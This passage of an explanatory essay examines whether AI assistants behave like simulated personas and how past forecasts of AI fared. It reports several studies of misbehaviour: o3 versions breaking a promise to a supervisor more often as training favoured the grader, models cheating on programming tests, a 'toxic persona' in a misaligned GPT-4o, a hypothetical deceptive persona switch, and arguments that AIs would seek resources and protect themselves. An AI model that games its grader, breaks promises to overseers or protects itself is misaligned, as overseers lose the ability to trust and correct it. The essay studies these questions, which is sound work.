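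These cases are weaker evidence than they seem. "Our ancestors" is a common phrase in articles about diet, so a network could produce it without simulating anyone. The blazer is harder to explain this way, because it fits a particular person in a particular situation. Another case supports the idea that assistants also draw on fictional AIs. Researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued the text with a goal of making paperclips. Its training as an assistant is unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but they are a standard example in writing about dangerous AI.

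Researchers have also looked for personas inside networks. In a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training, they found a pattern of activity that they called the "toxic persona". The pattern also appears when the network processes quotations from morally dubious characters. The model behaved worse when they strengthened the pattern and better when they suppressed it. Another study found a pattern that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. This pattern existed before the network was trained as an assistant, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

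Marks and colleagues point out that this evidence may be biased. Patterns left over from the first stage of training may be easier to interpret than new ones, because people already have names for what they represent. Researchers would then find mostly old patterns even if the second stage had created many new ones.

Some model behaviour doesn't look like any persona's. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed in its reasoning, answered "No", then corrected itself and apologised. Models have also claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues reply that an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water will write characters who get it wrong. On this view, such errors occur because the network simulates a competent person imperfectly.

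This is a reasonable explanation of each case, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If human-like behaviour counts as evidence for personas and strange behaviour counts as a failed simulation, nothing an assistant does could count against the theory. Its supporters need to specify in advance which mistakes would show that no persona was involved. The experiments that change a model's training are more useful because the theory predicts their results before anyone runs them.

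### How much of an assistant the persona explains

Marks and colleagues don't know how much of an assistant's behaviour comes from its persona, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is like a computer's operating system. It simulates the Assistant but has no aims of its own, so all the goals belong to the Assistant. At the other end, the network is like an alien creature with aims of its own, which wears the Assistant as a mask and might one day take it off. People who hold this view often call the creature a shoggoth, after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories.

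There are also possibilities in between. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The system as a whole would be deceptive, even though Alice is never asked about the Olympics and Bob is honest when he says he knows nothing about them. Someone who studied only the characters would miss the deception.

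One experiment suggests that the Assistant character's preferences can affect what a model writes for other characters. Researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 finish a message from a user who was tossing a coin. Heads meant the model would get a task it liked, a simple probability problem, and tails meant a task it disliked, planning how to poison a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before it was trained as an assistant, the network typically gave each result about a 50% chance across 50 versions of the experiment. The network itself may have acquired preferences, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters the network simulates.

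Once a network can simulate people who pursue goals, training can adapt that ability more easily than it can build a new one. This is the best reason to think that personas explain most of an assistant's behaviour. Marks and colleagues compare this reuse to the way evolution turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

AlphaZero shows that training can produce goal-directed behaviour without personas, so Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would make goals that belong to no persona more likely. They had not seen the persona theory become less useful in 2025, though, when post-training grew a great deal.

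### Whether a human-shaped identity fits an AI

An assistant with a persona may still lack a stable identity like a person's. We know which body and which memories a person means by "I", but an assistant's "I" could mean the present reply, the conversation, the network that runs millions of conversations at once, or a whole family of models. Some critics of anthropomorphism think that assistants act like separate individuals only because people expect them to. On this view, those expectations shape conversations and training, and records of both enter the text that later models learn from, so acting like a separate individual comes to seem natural.

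Some evidence supports this. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) cites work by Douglas and colleagues showing that a model's behaviour and self-descriptions can change depending on what people tell it about its identity. Marks and colleagues report that emotional conversations can make a model drift from the Assistant's usual character. When researchers asked one assistant to repeat a word many times, it eventually stopped answering and produced text that resembled its training data.

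These results show that the assistant's identity is easy to change, but it may still have one. People also behave differently at work and at home without lacking an identity. The results do make some predictions from human psychology less reliable. For example, we might expect an assistant to resist the end of a conversation because people fear death. Such resistance would make little sense if the assistant identified with the network, which still exists after the conversation ends.

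### Training that rewards pleasing the grader

The persona selection model predicts an assistant's aims from the characters in its training text. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and an automated grader rewards good results, might be another source of aims. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether this training teaches a model to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards, which they call reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that aims to help users and a model that aims to satisfy the grader will behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpfulness.

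The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and the other copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what the grader and users wanted, never how an AI behaved. If both copies then wrote code in the style they believed the grader preferred, the researchers could conclude that the grader's preferences influenced the models more than the users' preferences did.

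They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and invented European laws. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the others. When the grader wasn't involved in the conflict, the versions differed much less, so the later ones hadn't simply become more responsive to every authority.

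Another experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. These are the rates at which two of the versions broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

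In both cases, the model believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted. For their coding experiments, Højmark and colleagues measured such gaps in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because a plain difference between percentages can't grow much when one of them is already close to 0 or 100. The same calculation for the promises gives:

Early: ln(0.40 / 0.60) − ln(0.24 / 0.76) ≈ 0.7

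Late: ln(0.87 / 0.13) − ln(0.09 / 0.91) ≈ 4.2

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Someone who tested it only under those conditions would have thought training had improved its character.

Højmark and colleagues also tested a model that others had trained until it cheated on programming tests. It shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. In a second cheating model, the shift rose much less, from 2 points to 15.

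The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run. The increase was clear on some tasks but uncertain on others, and most of the tasks were short. The researchers also had to adjust their documents many times before models acted on them reliably, so a model that showed no effect might not have absorbed the new beliefs.

These results don't refute the persona selection model. Students who care only about their marks are familiar characters, so the training might have selected a persona like that, or it might have created a tendency to track graders that belongs to no character. Højmark and colleagues can't tell which happened, or whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Either way, assuming that the late version was a helpful, honest assistant would not have been enough to predict its behaviour.

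### Whether human-likeness would survive

A superintelligence that began as a language model might keep some human traits and lose others. Its knowledge of human concepts would probably last, because it would need them to deal with people and use their records. Traits that hurt its performance would be less likely to last. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning tended to get worse when it did. Developers who rewarded success at the game would also be training against panic, even if they didn't intend to.

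AIs seem less likely to keep human motives than human knowledge, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever aims lead to high scores. A trait that doesn't affect performance might last a long time because nothing removes it. But a system that redesigns itself could quickly lose its human traits, as Schneider accepts for AIs copied from brains.

Later systems will also learn from text by and about earlier AIs. Marks and colleagues suggest that this could create a concept of an AI assistant that each generation inherits from the last. Personas might then continue to explain how AIs behave while becoming less and less human. A superintelligence could use structure inherited from us in ways that nobody would guess from the original, much as a bat's wing shares its basic structure with a human arm but is used for flight.

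The essay *an anthropomorphic ai dilemma* sets a stricter standard for calling an AI human-like. Whether it gets angry, has confirmation bias or is slow at arithmetic doesn't matter. It would have to share most of the underlying sources of human ability, which the essay presumes nobody yet understands. An AI might acquire some of these by learning from text, since predicting the next line of an argument can require following the argument. The workspace in Claude may be an example. But a network could also learn to reproduce what people write by its own methods, just as Millière and Rathkopf's imaginary program adds numbers by its own methods.

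Human psychology is a reasonable first guide to an assistant that learned mostly from human writing, as long as we check the predictions we draw from it. It is a much poorer guide to a superintelligence, which would probably get more of its abilities from reinforcement learning or from design work by other AIs. We might not notice from talking to a superintelligence that its motives differ from ours, because language models first learn to imitate people, and it could still sound human after losing every human motive.

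## How past speculation about AI minds has fared

We can't yet check predictions about how a superintelligence thinks, but the record of older predictions about today's AI is evidence about which methods to trust. Some of those predictions came from trends, some from reasoning about causes, and some from experts' hunches.

### Tested abstractions or reasoning from causes

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would take over the world before anyone caught up. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%. They soon found that they disagreed on how to reason about something nobody has seen.

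Hanson relied on abstractions from research on economic growth. An abstraction keeps some features of a thing and ignores the rest. For example, to decide whether to hold up a hammer in a thunderstorm, we need to know that it conducts electricity, but not what it costs. Hanson, who titled one of his posts "Test Near, Apply Far", argued that thousands of researchers had spent decades testing growth theory's abstractions, which is a good reason to trust them in a new case.

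Hanson's test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team had a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet these tools didn't make the team radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. He saw no reason to expect a small team of AI minds to be an exception.

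Yudkowsky argued that a trend is a safe guide only while its causes stay the same. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, depends on human engineers. If minds that thought a million times faster replaced them, progress should speed up, however regular the trend had been. Similarly, we could predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or because we know how it affects nerves and muscles, but only the second method would work for the first person ever to drink it. Yudkowsky accepted that reasoning from causes gives only rough conclusions, and only where the evidence is lopsided.

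Hanson's method risks grouping things that differ in the way that matters. He treated animal brains, humans, farming and industry as a series of jumps in the rate of growth, and expected the next jump to fit the pattern, though he put the chance that it wouldn't at between a quarter and a half. Yudkowsky pointed out that no earlier trend would have predicted the first molecule that copied itself, but admitted that he might not have predicted the results without hindsight either. Yudkowsky's method risks producing a causal story that is convincing but leaves out something important, which nobody will notice until the event happens.

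Hanson wrote in *Vet Abstractions*, a later post on the blog Overcoming Bias, that discussions of AI risk rely too much on untested ideas. He suggested looking for examples that an idea should fit, and comparing its conclusions with those of other ideas that cover the same cases. A reader replied that respected scholars had taught mistaken medicine for centuries. An abstraction can be popular among experts for a long time without anyone running an experiment that could refute it.

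So far, Hanson's and Yudkowsky's methods have both missed the influence of human writing on how AI systems think. Hanson listed two routes to machine intelligence that both men considered feasible, writing the program by hand and copying a human brain. He thought copying was more likely to succeed first, while Yudkowsky favoured hand-coding. The strongest systems of 2026 fit neither description well, because they are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text. Human writing explains much of what researchers now find in language models, and neither route would have led anyone to predict its influence.

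When we apply general theories of mind to AI, we can use theories that have already been tested, as Hanson would recommend, or reason from causes, as Yudkowsky would. Psychologists had tested global workspace theory on people for decades before anyone looked for a workspace in Claude, while the argument from instrumental goals relies on causal reasoning. We can combine the two methods by working out what a causal argument implies for weaker systems and testing it there first.

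### Five famous predictions

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) developed a method for judging claims about AI. They restate a claim so that it can be shown to be false, look for hidden assumptions, compare it with any evidence, and work out how much still depends on the predictor's judgement. They also used a database of 257 predictions from between 1950 and 2012, 95 of which predicted when AI would arrive.

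Predictions of when human-level AI would arrive were little better than guesses. Leaving out dates after 2100, the predicted dates had a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else. Over a third of the predictors expected AI to arrive 15 to 25 years after they were writing, and the predictions whose dates had already passed showed the same pattern. Armstrong and colleagues weren't surprised, because experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right, and people who predict the arrival of human-level AI don't get that feedback.

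Armstrong and colleagues' first case study is the 1955 proposal for a summer conference at Dartmouth College, which gave artificial intelligence its name. It suggested that ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. The organisers were leading experts who had divided the problem into sensible parts. Armstrong and colleagues think the prediction would have looked very reliable at the time, but it was badly wrong. The organisers could formally model part of what they understood about thinking, and seem to have assumed they could model the rest.

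The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no background in AI, but did much better in 1965. He predicted that the programs of his time would struggle with ambiguous language and context, and noted how much people rely on unconscious processes to recognise objects. He was right about those difficulties, but went too far in suggesting that digital computers might be near their limit and that intelligent machines would have to be non-digital.

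Even an argument that seems to make no predictions may rest on an intuition that we can test. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word. He concluded that a program could behave exactly like a person and still understand nothing. This conclusion puts no limit on what programs can do. But if Searle was right that brains understand and programs don't, we might expect a team that builds with brain-like components to succeed before a team that programs ordinary computers. In 2014 it was too early to tell. Since then, teams using ordinary computers have gone far ahead, though they have also had far more money.

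The inventor Ray Kurzweil made many forecasts for 2009 in a 1999 book. Armstrong and colleagues divided them into 172 statements, and nine volunteers rated 42% of these as true or weakly true, which is impressive for such specific claims. In his own reviews, Kurzweil scored himself 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. The researchers therefore recommend trusting his model, which extends exponential trends in computing, more than his judgement.

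Omohundro argued that AI systems would seek resources and protect themselves. Armstrong and colleagues think such a system almost certainly could behave this way. The claim that it very probably would needs more assumptions, since many people have no wish to become more rational or more powerful. Anyone who makes this stronger claim has to explain why a superintelligence would differ from those people, or why they would change if they became superintelligent.

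Armstrong and colleagues also test trends by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. If the ancient Greeks had started an industrial revolution, or Europe had lacked coal, Hanson's jumps in growth would have come at other times, so their spacing may be an accident. Moore's law holds up better because it has continued through several changes of technology. But this test doesn't address Yudkowsky's objection, since human engineers design the chips in all these alternative histories.

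### Forecasters who expected too little

The Dartmouth organisers were too optimistic about AI progress, but recent forecasters have mostly underestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts came closer but still expected too little. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and the advances they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

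AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

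One of Todd's mistakes was to expect scores to rise by equal steps. Someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% may expect a later rise from 10% to 12%, but on a steady trend the comparable rise would be from 10% to 20%. Forecasters did better on the economy, where most correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment so far. We therefore can't correct forecasts just by making all of them bolder.

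Neither study directly tests methods for predicting how an AI would think, because both mainly concern what AI would do and when. Someone could predict the FrontierMath score correctly by extending a trend line, without knowing how the models solve the problems. But two of the mistakes involved views about cognition. Dreyfus thought that digital machines couldn't overcome the differences between their processing and ours. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. In both cases, the difference turned out to be less of an obstacle than the predictor had thought.

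### Critics who reject the idea of superintelligence

Some critics think that speculation about superintelligence starts from a flawed concept. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on the website The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence isn't a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. Kelly adds that every design involves trade-offs, so a general mind can't match specialised ones at everything.

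Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar point about scales, and the same reply applies. A system could beat people in nearly every domain even if there were no single scale. Armstrong and colleagues give a related answer to a mathematical argument that no intelligence can outperform all others in every possible situation. This is true, but one system could still outperform every human in every situation a human will ever meet.

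Some of Kelly's claims about what AI can do have held up better than others. As he said, no single machine does everything better than we do, and this is still true in late 2026. His claim about trade-offs looks weaker, since general-purpose models produced many of the year's mathematical discoveries. He also denied that AI was getting twice as smart even every ten years. There is no agreed measure of smartness, but the best FrontierMath score more than doubled in about nine months. Finally, he asked what evidence we have that human intelligence isn't already the maximum. Programs that beat every human at chess and Go are evidence that it isn't, at least in some domains.

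Kevin Kelly's best argument is against what he calls "thinkism", the belief that more intelligence is enough to solve our problems. He points out that nobody could learn how cells age just by reading everything written about them, because the answer depends on experiments that nobody has done. Richens and colleagues prove a similar result. The need for experiments would limit how fast a superintelligence could learn, but it doesn't rule one out.

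A draft book chapter, *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, agrees that intelligence has many dimensions and asks which of them a superintelligence is supposed to excel in. It argues that a system with the greatest possible intelligence would need so much computing power and time that its answers might come too late to be useful. That is a fair objection to a perfect mind, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require one. The chapter also finds no good reason to assume that a system with fluent language could become capable of scientific creativity. The discoveries of 2026 give us a good reason to assume this in mathematics. We have much less evidence about practical wisdom, which the chapter also considers.

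Other researchers accept the definition but doubt that anyone will build such a system. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suggested that AI might hit a "wall" of growing complexity that also limits people. Computers would then know far more than we do without being much more intelligent. Recent results show that any such wall is above the level of human experts in parts of mathematics, but not how far above. Brundage complains that critics often cite the failures of present systems as evidence against claims about future ones. Treating this year's successes as proof that progress will continue to superintelligence would be equally careless.

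### Telling a grounded conjecture from an unfounded one

The record suggests four conditions that a claim about a superintelligent mind should meet:

1. It names the theory behind it, so that other people can examine the evidence for that theory.
2. The theory covers the system in question. Dreyfus knew a lot about the programs of 1965, but his criticisms didn't apply to everything that people would later do with digital computers. Minsky worked through only arithmetic before extending his argument to objects, causes and goals.
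3. Every extra premise is visible. Schneider's predictions do well here because they openly assume that an AI derives from a brain.
4. Some observation would count against it.

The fourth condition doesn't require observing a superintelligence. If a theory implies that every capable mind needs a workspace, a capable network without one would count against the theory now. A claim can meet all four conditions and still be false. The Dartmouth organisers stated their main assumption openly and set a deadline, so we can clearly say they were wrong.

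### An audit: "a superintelligence will have no emotions"

Kelly's list of possible minds includes "a superlogic mind without emotion". He claims only that such a mind could exist, not that any superintelligence would be like this.

The claim that a superintelligence would have fewer emotions may rest on the theory that emotions interfere with reasoning. Gemini's reasoning tended to get worse when it expressed panic during a game, which is a little evidence for this theory. But the theory comes from watching people, and emotions often help people too. Fear, for example, makes someone jump out of the way of a car before they have had time to think. To apply the theory to a superintelligence, we would also have to assume that a mind that reasons well enough no longer benefits from emotions. Whether this is plausible depends on what counts as an emotion.

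If an emotion is any lasting internal state that changes how a system responds to the same situation, the claim that an AI would have no emotions is almost certainly false, because Nayebi's theorems imply that capable agents need such states in many environments. But on this definition a heating system with a holiday setting also has emotions, so anyone making the claim probably means something else by the word.

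A better definition might be a state that changes attention, memory, learning and action at once, as fear does. Such a state is useful to an animal that has no time to work out each change separately. A superintelligence could face emergencies too, and a very large one would have to cope with slow signals between its parts. But if it could think much faster than events unfolded, it might be able to work out each change separately. On this definition, we can't yet say whether the claim is true. Researchers could train agents without human data in simulated worlds full of sudden dangers, then look for a single internal state that controls all of these changes. If the agents did just as well after researchers disabled that state, the claim would look more plausible.

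The speaker may instead mean human emotions such as anger and disgust. Yudkowsky's argument from evolution is a reason not to expect these unless the system acquires them another way. An emulation of a human brain could get angry as soon as it started running. A system that began as a language model might learn something like anger from human writing, then lose it if later training rewarded calmer behaviour. The claim is false for emulations, uncertain for systems that began as language models, and plausible for systems with neither origin.

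In 1884 the psychologist William James defended another view, that an emotion is the feeling of changes in one's own body, such as a racing heart. On this view, a superintelligence without a body would have no emotions by definition, and we could infer nothing from this about how it made decisions.

Finally, the speaker may mean that a superintelligence would feel nothing. That claim depends on a theory of consciousness, and researchers don't agree on one or on what observation would settle the matter. The claim therefore fails the fourth condition, as does the claim that a superintelligence would certainly have feelings.

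The best-supported version of the claim, which is much narrower than the original, is that a superintelligence neither copied from a brain nor trained on human writing would probably not get angry the way people do. We would have to reconsider even this if agents that had learned only in simulated worlds made an effort to punish opponents they would never meet again, even though doing so left the agents worse off.
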